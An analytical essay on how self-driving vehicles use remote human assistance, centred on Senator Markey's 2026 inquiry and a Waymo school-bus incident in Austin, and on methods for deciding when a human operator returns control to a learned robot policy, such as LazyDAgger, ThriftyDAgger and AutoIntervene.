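Much of the public detail about this work comes from letters between US Senator Edward Markey and seven companies. On 3 February 2026, he sent 14 questions to Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and to May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which develop or run self-driving passenger vehicles. All seven replied by the end of March, and his office published its conclusions in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) promised that the company's trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find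 a safe way to do so. Most of the other companies gave similar assurances. The letters are good evidence of what the companies intend, but not of how reliably their vehicles behave that way.

### From the question to the restart

An ADS requests remote advice when it can't interpret a situation with confidence. Motional's vehicles come to a safe stop before requesting help, and most of the company's remote interactions involve a vehicle that is stationary or moving very slowly. Waymo's vehicles also send requests in some situations that they could confidently handle alone. Waymo's system assigns each request to an available operator certified for that type of question, who reviews the scene and enters an answer.

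While waiting for an operator's answer, the ADS keeps control of the vehicle and continues working on the problem. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the ADS resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before an operator answers. If an answer arrives in time, the ADS compares it with what the sensors currently detect, then uses it, delays acting on it or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, an operator suggested a route, but the vehicle waited because a cyclist was about to enter that route. When the road cleared, the vehicle backed up to make room, then merged back into traffic after the operator proposed it.

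The ADS settles most questions before an operator answers, so the answers that affect its driving probably come from the harder scenes. Some of these scenes, such as a bus half hidden behind a truck, will be hard for a person too. The error rate across all answers could therefore understate the error rate among the answers that vehicles act on. Waymo rates its operators on correctness and handling time but gave Markey no figures for either.

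The speed of the process also affects who sees the restart. In the remote-driving process that Wolf and Diermeyer's experts described, the operator watches the vehicle until the two disconnect. A Waymo operator returns to the pool once the ADS has received the advice and proceeded, so the operator may see only the start of the movement. If the vehicle needs help again half a block later, its new request may reach somebody who doesn't know what the first operator answered.

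### Facts, approvals, paths and direct driving

The four kinds of remote help differ in how much of the person's input the software can check.

When an operator supplies a fact, the software still makes the driving decision. Waymo's simplest requests are for facts such as whether anyone is in the vehicle or whether it is clean. Other facts, such as whether a bus has its stop signals on, can determine what the vehicle does next.

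A remote operator's approval applies to a plan the vehicle has already computed. May Mobility's operators can approve choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour, which lifts a limit on what it may do. If an operator lets a vehicle cross a solid line to get round a parked van, the software needs a rule for when that permission ends, or the vehicle may cross the next solid line too. Similarly, when a person pushes a robot arm, it can be unclear whether the push applies once or every time.

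An operator can also suggest a path that the vehicle had not proposed. In Motional's example, a vehicle faces a blocked pick-up area, and the operator might suggest two lane changes instead of waiting for the traffic to clear. The software can compare such a path with the obstacles it detects.

In direct driving, the operator controls the vehicle's motion, and the software can only set limits on it. Of the seven companies, only Tesla described using direct driving.

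| Company | Help that operators give | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Information and advice, for example at an unusual road closure | No |
| May Mobility | Approve a choice the vehicle proposes, or suggest one | No |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan, suggest another path, direct it to move or stop | No |
| Nuro | Limited, structured input in ambiguous situations | No |
| Tesla | Advice, a new path or destination, short nudges forwards or backwards | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
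| Waymo | Answers to questions, suggested paths | No, though it has an unused tool for moving a stopped vehicle at 2 mph |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No |

Motional's vehicles send their proposed plan with the request for advice, and Zoox's operators can see the vehicle's planned actions, so these operators have some warning of the next movement.

A remote operator may suggest a path after a collision as well as around a blocked lane. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Santa Monica, California, braked from 17 mph but hit a nine-year-old who was crossing quickly between stopped cars near her school. She walked to the curb with minor injuries, and the vehicle came to rest in its lane. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's page *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a Waymo operator in Michigan called 911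 and later gave the vehicle directions to the curb, where it waited for the police. Before a vehicle restarts after a collision like this, a person or an automated system has to confirm where the injured person is.

#### Tesla's and Waymo's limits

Tesla lets a remote operator drive a vehicle directly only after trying every other available intervention. The operator can take control only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then caps its speed at 10 mph. The cybersecurity section of Tesla's letter is stricter, requiring direct input to start from a standstill. The software also limits acceleration, and checks the connection and the vehicle's systems before it accepts any command. Tesla says direct driving is meant to move a vehicle out of a bad position without waiting for somebody to reach it.

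When the operator finishes, the Tesla takes back full control and, like a robot arm, risks acting on an outdated plan. For instance, if the operator has steered around a barrier, a route computed before the takeover could lead back through it.

Tesla robotaxis have also crashed while a remote operator was driving them. Those crashes are evidence about teleoperation, while a crash in the seconds after the operator stopped driving would be evidence about how the ADS behaves after a handback. A total that combined both as "crashes involving remote operators" would not show how risky either the remote driving or the restart is.

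Waymo's tool is for a vehicle that has stopped on a high-speed road, in the lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained operator in the US can prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. By February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Waymo maintains that it doesn't use remote driving, and the operator can't steer freely. But the tool is close to remote driving, because the operator chooses a movement instead of supplying information.

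### How old an answer is when it arrives

Latency is the time a message takes to travel between the vehicle and the operator. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, which are in the Philippines. Markey's office collected figures from four other companies:

| Company | One-way latency |
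|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, with a worst case of 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to operator, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Zoox | Worst case of 333 ms |

Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case.

Markey's staff regard this spread as a safety problem. They cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but note that no research or federal standard has established a dangerous latency for remote assistance. The companies reply that an operator who only advises doesn't have to react in time to prevent a collision, because the ADS does that. This reply is reasonable for every company except Tesla. At 10 mph, a vehicle travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, so a remote driver would be steering by a view from more than a metre behind the vehicle's actual position.

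For remote assistance, the operator's response time matters more than the transmission delay. Waymo put the average time from request to advice at "a matter of seconds", including transmission. If advice from a US operator took five seconds in all, the 0.3-second round trip would be 6% of that. Using an operator in the Philippines would add another 0.2 seconds to the round trip.

In five seconds, a car at 35 mph covers 78 metres, a traffic light can change and a school bus can extend its stop arms. A remote operator's answer could therefore be correct for the picture they saw but out of date for the street. An action chunk that a robot arm's policy predicts before a handback can be out of date in the same way. Software could store the time of the picture with each answer and discard the answer if the relevant part of the scene had since changed.

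Waymo wrote that its automated driving system keeps validating suggestions while communicating with operators and is designed to respond if the surroundings change. This protects better against a new obstacle, which the sensors can detect, than against a change in whatever the software couldn't interpret in the first place.

### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and the two stop arms on its left side were out. The street has two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central divider, so Texas law required traffic from both directions to stop.

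According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo vehicle was the first to stop for a school bus facing the opposite direction. Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo vehicle sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car, going in the same direction as the Waymo vehicle, passed the bus. An operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo vehicle then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, and none crashed.

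When it published this account in March 2026, the NTSB was still investigating and had not determined a cause.

The published facts don't fit well with either of the possible explanations Markey's staff raised, that the operator had no US driver's licence or that a slow connection had given the operator outdated information. The operator was in Michigan, and according to the staff, the Waymo operators who don't need a US licence are the ones overseas. A delayed image would explain the operator's answer only if it showed the bus before the stop arms came out. Waymo's median latency doesn't rule out a long delay on one connection, but the arms were still out when the vehicle left.

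The traffic might have misled the operator. Four cars had driven past the bus by the time the answer came, and someone glancing at the scene could have assumed the signals were off. This is a guess, but investigators could check it against the pictures the operator received.

### Why the vehicle could reject a path but not an answer

The following explanation is analysis, not a finding of the NTSB. It assumes that the vehicle sent its question because the software was unsure.

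When the operator suggested a path that a cyclist was about to enter, the software had detected the cyclist, predicted where the cyclist would go and found a conflict with the path, so it had strong evidence of the cyclist without relying on the operator.

In Austin, the operator's answer concerned the very point on which the software's evidence was weak. Suppose the software estimates a probability $p$ that the bus has active signals, and its designers assume that operators answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. By Bayes' rule, which combines an earlier estimate with new evidence, the probability after a "No" is:

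$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{"No"}) = \frac{0.02\,p}{0.02\,p + 0.98\,(1-p)}$$

| Software's estimate before asking | Estimate after "No" |
|---|---|
| 60% | 3% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 99% | 67% |

If the software had been 99% confident that the signals were on, it would still rate them as probably on after the answer, and could reasonably reject it. But it would also have had little reason to ask. At 60% confidence, the answer is almost decisive, because a system that consults people when it's unsure has to give their answers a lot of weight.

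Waymo's vehicles sometimes ask for advice when they could proceed confidently without it, so a request may not mean that the software was unsure. The vehicle's logs may show how sure the software was before the answer arrived. If it was nearly certain that the signals were on and drove off anyway, it gave the operator's answer too much weight. If it was unsure, the flaw was letting a single answer settle the question.

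A collision check wouldn't have caught the mistake either. Other cars were driving past the bus, so the way was physically open. Drivers must still wait, because a child may be about to step into the road. A collision check can therefore allow a movement that is illegal and dangerous.

#### What could make a wrong "No" less harmful

The software could require more certainty before the vehicle moves. If the vehicle moves when there is a 3% chance that the signals are on, it would illegally pass a bus in about three of every 100 such cases, while waiting usually causes only a short delay. The vehicle could stay stopped while the software asks a second operator. If that person also answered "No", and the two made their mistakes independently, the probability that the signals are on would fall to about 0.06%. The real improvement would be smaller, because an unclear picture could mislead both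 people in the same way.

The question could also be narrower. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two facts, and "No" could mean that it isn't a school bus or that its signals are off, so the software can't compare the answer with the matching part of its own evidence. The software could compare the answers to "Are the red lights flashing?" and "Is a stop arm out?" with its camera images. A line such as "The vehicle will pass the bus if you answer No" would also show the operator the effect of the answer.

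Designers could also let the vehicle act on any "Yes" at once but require confirmation of a "No", because a mistaken "No" sends the vehicle past children, whereas a mistaken "Yes" only keeps it waiting.

In January 2024, a Waymo vehicle in San Francisco drove through a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A self-driving vehicle can normally detect a red light, so the software should have had better grounds for refusing than it did in Austin. But it can't refuse every command to go through a red light, because an operator may need to send a vehicle through when the light is broken or an officer is waving traffic on. When a command contradicts a clear signal, the software could prompt the operator for a reason before the vehicle moves.

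These errors can also persist after the vehicle resumes driving. Motional wrote that path plans reviewed by its operators can become training data for its software. If a company trained its software on operators' mistaken answers, its vehicles could learn to repeat the mistakes without asking an operator.

### Vehicles that restarted too soon without remote advice

A robotaxi can stop for a school bus and then pass it without having received wrong remote advice. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles because they sometimes started moving again while a bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

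Waymo's software includes features that keep its vehicles from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes calculated that a Waymo vehicle waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo updated every affected vehicle so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying still for the bus.

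To a bystander, a restart of this kind looks just like one that follows an operator's wrong answer, but the two need different fixes. The November update changed how the software weighed two goals, which would not correct an operator's "No". The Austin vehicle passed the bus in January, eight weeks after that update, following an answer from a person. Training operators, in turn, would not fix the software fault.

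Most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to NHTSA, which opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the update had fixed the defect (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports 19 violations recorded by Austin schools and six by Atlanta schools, along with Waymo's statement that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. These totals don't separate vehicles that restarted on their own from those that first sent a query to an operator.

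In November 2026, Waymo also filed a recall over how its vehicles respond to people directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a collision involving a Waymo vehicle that had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, and that the vehicles had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

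Neither account mentions remote assistance, but the officer, like a remote operator, is a person outside the vehicle who decides when it may go. A signal to stop should hold until the officer signals otherwise. If the software drops the instruction when it loses sight of the officer, a passing truck that blocks its view can cause the vehicle to start moving. A rule in the robot memory system that Senthilkumaran and colleagues built would help here. The system never withdraws a fact merely because the robot can no longer detect the object.

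### What the companies promised and withheld

Markey's staff concluded that all seven companies had claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and that the Austin incident cast doubt on this claim. The companies worded the claim differently, so the objection applies more strongly to some than to others.

In its letter, Zoox made one of the broadest promises, that a robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Aurora wrote that its software would not accept an unsafe recommendation. Motional gave an object in the planned path as an example of a risk that would stop its vehicle. Waymo wrote that it designed the ADS to refuse unsafe path suggestions, and that the ADS can reject them when it deems this appropriate. Tesla described limits on what operators can do, but didn't promise that the software would ignore bad advice.

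The Austin incident involved a Waymo vehicle, but it directly contradicts a promise like Zoox's. It doesn't contradict Waymo's narrower promise about paths, because the operator supplied a fact and the vehicle chose its own path. Keeping that promise didn't protect people near the bus, however. Waymo's statement that its software can reject an operator's answer also didn't rule out the software accepting a wrong one.

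Several companies also stressed that their vehicles remain safe without help. If nobody answers, an Aurora truck pulls over safely, and Waymo's vehicles can find a place to stop if they lose the connection. This suggests that the vehicles need operators to keep going but not to be safe, though Markey's staff take it as a sign that the vehicles depend on their operators. However, the fallback doesn't protect against a wrong answer. The Austin vehicle was already stationary, and it would probably have been safer if no answer had arrived.

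All seven companies refused to disclose how often their operators intervene. Motional came closest, writing that unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now, but those shares don't measure how often operators help. Waymo also withheld, as confidential business information, its ratio of operators to vehicles, its internal manuals and its record of incidents in which remote assistance played a part. May Mobility withheld much the same material.

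Motional was the only company to state plainly that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near-miss. May Mobility and Zoox referred Markey to the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA. Those reports would not have revealed the Austin incident, because it did not involve a crash. Waymo declined to describe such incidents in a letter dated 17 February, five weeks after its vehicle passed the bus.

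#### Waymo's reply

Waymo had answered many of these criticisms in that letter, before the staff published their report. It argued that the number of requests is "not material" to judging the ADS because many are precautionary and most resolve without an answer. It also wrote that requests per mile had fallen materially and that disclosing the figures would help competitors.

The company's objection to the raw number is reasonable, because that number would count a cleanliness check and a question about a school bus equally. It would be more useful to report how many times per million miles a vehicle moved based on a person's answer, and what share of those answers proved wrong. Waymo may have the records to calculate both, since it logs every interaction and regularly audits the logs.

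Waymo also pointed to an independent audit in 2025 by TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company. The auditors spent several days at a remote assistance centre, examined training and daily practice, and confirmed that the work met an industry definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. The audit is better evidence that operators don't drive than the company's own assurance, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the software would reject incorrect information from an operator.

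Waymo disclosed enough to calculate an upper limit on the human attention its vehicles receive. About 70 operators are on duty at any time, for some 3,000 vehicles that drive more than four million miles a week. If they all worked without pause, they would provide about 42 million seconds of attention a week, or at most 10.6 seconds per mile. The true figure must be lower, because operators wait for requests and some handle collisions and calls to the police. The operators therefore could not be supervising the whole fleet continuously, and a vehicle that restarts on a wrong answer will usually have to detect the mistake itself.

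## Choosing the moment to return control to a learned policy

Unlike a remote operator who only answers a robotaxi's question, the operator of a robot arm has to decide when to return control. Suppose she frees a jammed gripper by tilting it and pulling it out sideways, then returns control while it is still tilted and low beside the crate. The software drops its old plan, takes new pictures and measures the arm's pose correctly. But the policy's new prediction is unreliable because no demonstration passed through that pose, and the arm may push a cup into the side of the crate. To prevent this, either the operator has to bring the arm to a state the policy can handle before returning control, or the software has to refuse control until she does.

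### Letting go by eye

Operators usually choose the moment themselves, as with the arms that Ai and colleagues built. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues, 2025), an arm scoops rice from one bowl into another. The operator holds down a trigger to take over when the spoon is about to spill, and releases it once she judges the arm is in a good state again.

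Ingelhag and colleagues then retrained the policy on these corrections. With 40 recordings, half of them corrections, it moved an average of 35.4 grams of rice in 45 seconds, compared with 19.8 grams when all 40 were complete demonstrations. The corrections were useful training data, but the weight of the rice doesn't measure how often the policy failed just after a handback.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues point out in *LazyDAgger* (2021) that choosing when to return control "requires guessing how the robot will behave". The policy fails if the operator returns control too early, but if she waits too long, she wastes time and records movements that the policy already makes well.

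### When the user creates the unfamiliar state

In *Imagining In-distribution States*, Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues studied partitioned control, in which a person controls some of a robot's movements while its policy controls the rest. Their robot arm had learned to carry cups without spilling. Eighteen people watched it carry a cup of beads successfully, then used the arm to "water" five containers in a row. The policy moved the cup along the row, and the person rotated the robot's wrist to pour.

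Pouring put the robot in a state that its training had penalised, and the arm tended to move away from the participant instead of along the middle of the row. Participants had no reason to expect this, because they had seen only successful runs. Five of them eventually worked out that they could wait until the cup was nearly at the end and pour while the arm moved back.

Sheidlower and colleagues compared this unaltered policy with two alternatives. One stopped the arm's travel while the cup was spilling. The other, called IODA, detected when the robot's state $s$ was unlike any in the successful runs, and gave the policy the nearest familiar state instead:

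$$s_{\text{given}} = \arg\min_{s' \in D} d(s, s')$$

Here $D$ is the set of states from successful runs and $d$ is a distance measure. The policy therefore received the state of a level cup and kept moving along the row while the person poured. Participants rated IODA closest to their expectations, followed by stopping and then the unaltered policy. IODA also produced the best pouring, though its advantage over stopping was small (p = 0.020).

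Replacing the state worked because the cup's tilt didn't affect where the cup should go. After a jam, the difference between the actual state and the familiar one might matter a great deal. If the gripper is beside the crate and the nearest familiar state is above the crate, a policy given the familiar state could drive the gripper into the crate's side. Stopping is safer in that case, even though it surprised participants more.

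### Returning control at every pause

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, return full control to the policy whenever the operator's input falls almost to zero. While she is steering, the software combines her command with the policy's. They tested three ways of setting the operator's share of authority, $\beta$: full control, an equal split, and a share that depends on the angle $\theta$ between the two commands. Written for the operator's share, the third rule is:

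$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{6\cos\theta}}$$

The operator's share is about 0.2% when the two commands point the same way, 50% when they are at right angles, and 99.8% when they are opposed.

In ten simulated tasks with changed objects, positions or instructions, the policy succeeded 15.0% of the time alone and 93.2% of the time when the operator could take over fully. She steered during only 11.7% of the steps. The angle rule raised success to 97.4%, with steering during 30.0% of the steps. On a real arm, the angle rule averaged 98.3% across three tasks in which the policy alone had succeeded 50%, 25% and 5% of the time.

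Such quick returns probably worked because the policy still had the necessary skills. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the policy often reached to where an object had been in training, so a nudge towards the right place could be enough. A jam that leaves the arm in an awkward pose would be a harder test.

The angle rule also makes some releases abrupt. When the operator's commands match the policy's, she has almost no authority, so letting go changes little. When she is steering against the policy, she has nearly all the authority, and pausing to think gives the policy full control just when its commands differ most from hers. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when the policy is "confidently wrong". They used only one operator for each benchmark, so it isn't clear how well other people would time their pauses.

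### Separate thresholds for takeover and return

Software can also decide when to return control by comparing the operator's actions with the policy's. An early method, SafeDAgger, trained a classifier to predict whether these actions would differ by more than a threshold, and used the prediction to switch control in both directions. Near the threshold, control could pass back and forth repeatedly. The classifier could also end a correction after only a moment if it wrongly predicted that the policy would now match the operator.

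LazyDAgger changed the return rule in two ways. While the operator is in control, her command $a_H$ is known, so the software measures its difference from the policy's proposed command $a_R$ instead of predicting it. It also returns control only when that difference is below a stricter threshold than the one for takeover:

$$\|a_R - a_H\| < \tau_{\text{return}}, \qquad \tau_{\text{return}} < \tau_{\text{takeover}}$$

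Engineers call the gap between the thresholds hysteresis. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 °C and off at 20 °C doesn't switch repeatedly when the temperature hovers around 19 °C. Similarly, if the difference between commands went from 0.49 to 0.52 to 0.48, a single threshold of 0.5 would switch control at each step. With a return threshold of 0.1, the operator would keep control throughout.

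Hoque and colleagues compared the two methods, with ten trials of each, on an arm that smoothed, aligned and folded fabric. Both methods used the same rule to request help, so the difference comes mainly from the rule for returning control.

| Method | Successes | Switches of control, all trials | Human actions, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 2 of 10 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 of 10 | 21 | 43 |

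LazyDAgger kept the operator in control for longer than SafeDAgger did, but interrupted them less. If one switch takes as much time as $L$ actions, the total work is $53L + 34$ for SafeDAgger and $21L + 43$ for LazyDAgger. LazyDAgger is therefore less work whenever $L$ exceeds 0.28, which is true for almost any real operator.

### Adding novelty and risk

Even when the operator and the policy agree on the next action, the policy may be unable to finish the task. For example, a ring may be in a familiar place but wedged against the peg it should slide over. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) therefore estimates both how unfamiliar a state is and how likely the policy is to fail from it.

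For novelty, they trained several copies of the policy on different samples of the data and measured how much the copies' outputs varied. For risk, they trained a network, $\hat{Q}$, to estimate the probability that the policy would reach its goal, discounted so that later success counts for less:

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

The software requests a takeover if either measure is too high:

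$$\text{Novelty}(s) > \delta_h \quad \text{or} \quad \text{Risk}(s,a_R) > \rho_h$$

It returns control only if the policy agrees with the person and the risk is low:

$$\|a_R - a_H\|^2 < \delta_r \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Risk}(s,a_R) < \rho_r$$

The person chooses roughly how often the robot may ask for help, and the software sets the risk thresholds from past data. At a rate of 1%, the robot asks for help when the estimated risk is above the 99th percentile for states it has visited. The software returns control to the learned policy only when the estimated risk is below the median for those states.

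After training on a simulated task of placing a ring over a peg, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded alone in 73 of 100 trials. The policy succeeded in 57 trials when a person had chosen when to take and return control during training, and in 48 when trained with LazyDAgger. Removing either the novelty or the risk criterion from ThriftyDAgger reduced its successes to 49. With ThriftyDAgger, the human supplied 43.6 actions per training episode, about twice as many as when she chose when to take and return control.

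These results measure the policy's performance after training, not how well it did each time control returned to it. When help was available during the test, ThriftyDAgger and the person choosing the moments herself both succeeded in all 20 trials. The case for letting software choose is stronger when one person supervises several robots. Ten people, each supervising three simulated robots, averaged 9.2 completed tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 when they had to watch all three and choose the moments themselves.

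### Measuring how unfamiliar a state is

People often do the same thing in different ways, so a policy may be ready even when its commands differ from the operator's. In *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024) avoid comparing the two. They train one network to copy the outputs of another, randomly initialised network on the policy's training data. The copy is less accurate on unfamiliar states, so its error measures novelty. Their method, RND-DAgger, returns control after the error has stayed below a threshold for $W$ steps in a row, and uses the same threshold to request a takeover.

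Ingelhag and colleagues measured novelty with the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d_M = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is a list of 1,056 numbers that encode the camera images and the arm's pose, $\mu$ is the average of such lists in the training data, and $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers vary together. Ignoring correlations, the formula divides each number's deviation by its typical variation, so a deviation of 3 counts as 1 if the number typically varies by 3, but as 6 if it typically varies by 0.5.

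In one trial, the policy trained on 20 demonstrations moved its spoon outside the target bowl and got stuck, and its distance peaked at about 160. The best policy's distance stayed below 100 throughout the trial. Ingelhag and colleagues calculated each policy's distances using its own encoder and training data, so the two figures are not strictly on the same scale, and neither can serve as a general threshold.

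The distance also missed some differences and reacted to irrelevant ones. Two policies with similar distances moved 41.0 and 49.2 grams of rice, and the distance jumped when the robot stopped abruptly and the camera shook. Ingelhag and colleagues calculated the distances after the trials and did not use them to switch control. A rule that used the distance to switch control during a trial would have to distinguish the jolt of a handback from a dangerous state.

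### Checking the policy's next actions

*AutoIntervene* (August 2026), by Tang and Zhi, examines what the policy is about to do as well as how familiar the scene looks. While the operator corrects the robot, the policy keeps predicting actions without moving it. *AutoIntervene* compares those predictions with successful runs and returns control to the policy once they match well enough.

The robot has two arms and three cameras, and the operator moves two matching leader arms by hand. The policy predicts 100 actions at a time, and the software checks the first 40, about 1.3 seconds of motion. Before the robot starts, the software builds a library from the policy's training runs. For each moment in those runs, it stores an encoded version of the camera images and the 40 actions that followed.

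During a correction, the software searches the whole library, because the operator may have completed a step or undone one. While the policy is in control, it searches only short stretches that move forward through the task, since a similar image from another stage could make the wrong action look right.

For each library entry $m$, the software compares the current image from each camera, $e_t^{(c)}$, with the stored one, $e^{(c)}$, and keeps the worst match:

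$$s_t(m) = \min_c \text{sim}\left(e_t^{(c)}, e^{(c)}\right)$$

The similarity, sim, is 1 for a perfect match. Using the worst camera prevents a good overhead view from hiding a problem at the wrist. The software selects the 16 most similar entries and measures how far the policy's proposed actions, $A_t$, are from the actions stored with each, $A$. It does this separately for each arm, $g$:

$$d_{t,g}(m) = \left\| \frac{A_t^{(g)} - A^{(g)}}{\sigma_g} \right\|_2$$

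Dividing by $\sigma_g$, the standard deviation of each command, puts joints and grippers on a common scale. Each arm has seven commands per action, so the comparison covers 280 numbers. If they all differed by one standard deviation, the distance would be $\sqrt{280}$, or about 16.7.

For each arm, the software then selects the three entries with the closest actions, a set called $\mathcal{P}_g$. The arm with the larger average distance, $g^*$, determines both scores:

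$$r_t = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{m \in \mathcal{P}_{g^*}} d_{t,g^*}(m), \qquad s_t = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{m \in \mathcal{P}_{g^*}} s_t(m)$$

The first score is the action risk, which the software averages over the last five checks to give $\bar r_t$. The second is the visual support. The software accepts the policy's proposal if

$$s_t \geq \theta_s \quad \text{and} \quad \bar r_t \leq \theta_r$$

#### Setting the thresholds

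To set the thresholds, Tang and Zhi kept six successful demonstrations out of the training data and calculated the same scores on them:

$$\theta_s = \hat{Q}_{\alpha}(S_{\text{cal}}), \qquad \theta_r = \hat{Q}_{1-\alpha}(R_{\text{cal}})$$

Here $\hat{Q}_p$ is the value below which a fraction $p$ of the scores fall, and $S_{\text{cal}}$ and $R_{\text{cal}}$ are the visual support and action risk scores from the six demonstrations. The value of $\alpha$ was 0.30 for returning control and 0.05 for taking it away. The policy therefore regains control only when its proposal looks fairly ordinary, and loses control only when a proposal looks very unusual.

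Each of the return rule's tests rejects 30% of the moments in good demonstrations, so together they reject between 30% and 60%. This should rarely delay the operator for long, because the software checks 30 times a second while she is in control.

Control returns after two acceptances in a row, and a rejection resets the count. In this constructed example, the thresholds are 0.90 for visual support and 6.0 for action risk:

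| Check | Visual support | Action risk | Result | Acceptances in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 9.1 | Rejected | 0 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 7.4 | Rejected, because only the view matches | 0 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 5.8 | Accepted | 1 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 5.5 | Rejected, because the view no longer matches | 0 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 5.2 | Accepted | 1 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 5.0 | Accepted | 2, so control returns |

### How well the software timed its returns

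Tang and Zhi tested the software on nine real tasks. Seven formed the main comparison: taking apart a pegged object, passing a wooden potato between the hands and into a box, folding a towel, packing a towel into a bag, packing a lidded box, sorting wooden plants and packing a towel into a box. The other two were longer and involved two towels.

After two rounds of corrections and retraining with automatic switching, the policies succeeded without help in an average of 80.0% of trials across the seven tasks. The average was 68.6% when a person chose when to switch, and 56.0% after ten extra full demonstrations per task. The operator was in control for an average of 122.9 seconds per task with automatic switching and 179.9 seconds with manual switching. Tang and Zhi argue that people kept control too long and diluted the training data with movements the policy already handled, but they did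 not test this explanation separately.

They tested the returns directly on one step, opening the lid of a box. In ten runs, they moved the box 5 cm so that the policy's grasp failed. A return was valid if it came after the operator had restored the box and guided the gripper to the lid. Recall is the share of opportunities for a valid return that the software used, counting only runs with a valid takeover. Precision is the share of all its returns that were valid. Each run ended when the lid was open, 60 seconds had passed, or control had gone back and forth five times.

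| Method | Recall of returns | Precision of returns |
|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LazyDAgger | 0.00 | No returns |
| RND-DAgger, 5 familiar steps required | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RND-DAgger, 30 familiar steps required | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| AutoIntervene without action risk | 0.56 | 0.56 |

LazyDAgger never returned control, because the operator's commands stayed too different from the policy's. Its fabric robot chose whole pick-and-pull moves, and a person and a policy may agree more easily on those than on continuous movements of two arms.

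Without the action-risk test, AutoIntervene sometimes returned control too early. The rates imply that four of its nine returns were premature. A scene can look right while the policy's proposed actions are still wrong, as in the second check of the constructed example. Adding the test prevented these early returns.

RND-DAgger had a problem with immediate re-takeover. It used one threshold for both directions, so a small rise in novelty after a return could send control straight back to the operator. The version that required 30 familiar steps made about 50 returns in ten runs, and only six were valid. Waiting longer before each return did not stop the cycle.

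AutoIntervene's perfect recall comes from ten runs of one step with one disturbance, so at 95% confidence the true recall could be as low as about 74%. Tang and Zhi also adapted the older methods to a robot and policy quite different from the ones their inventors used, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

Automatic return can itself surprise the operator. Two checks take less than a tenth of a second, and when the policy regains control it moves the leader arms as well as the robot, so an operator about to make one more adjustment could feel the arms start to move in her hands. The software could instead signal that the policy is ready and return control only when she lets go, which would combine its check with her knowledge of whether she has finished.

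### When an AI model does the correcting

Another AI model can take the operator's place. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, used a vision-language model to supervise robot policies in simulated kitchens. Before returning control, the model moves the robot until the target is visible and within reach, keeps hold of any object in the gripper, and repeats the instruction for the current step. It checks for progress a short time later.

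With GPT-6 Astra as the supervisor, success rose from 57.5% to 70.5% over 200 scenes. But 13 of the 35 first interventions that followed a recorded error did not lead to success on the affected step. In five of those 13, the policy failed to find or select its target after regaining control. So a target can be visible and within reach but still in a state the policy can't handle.

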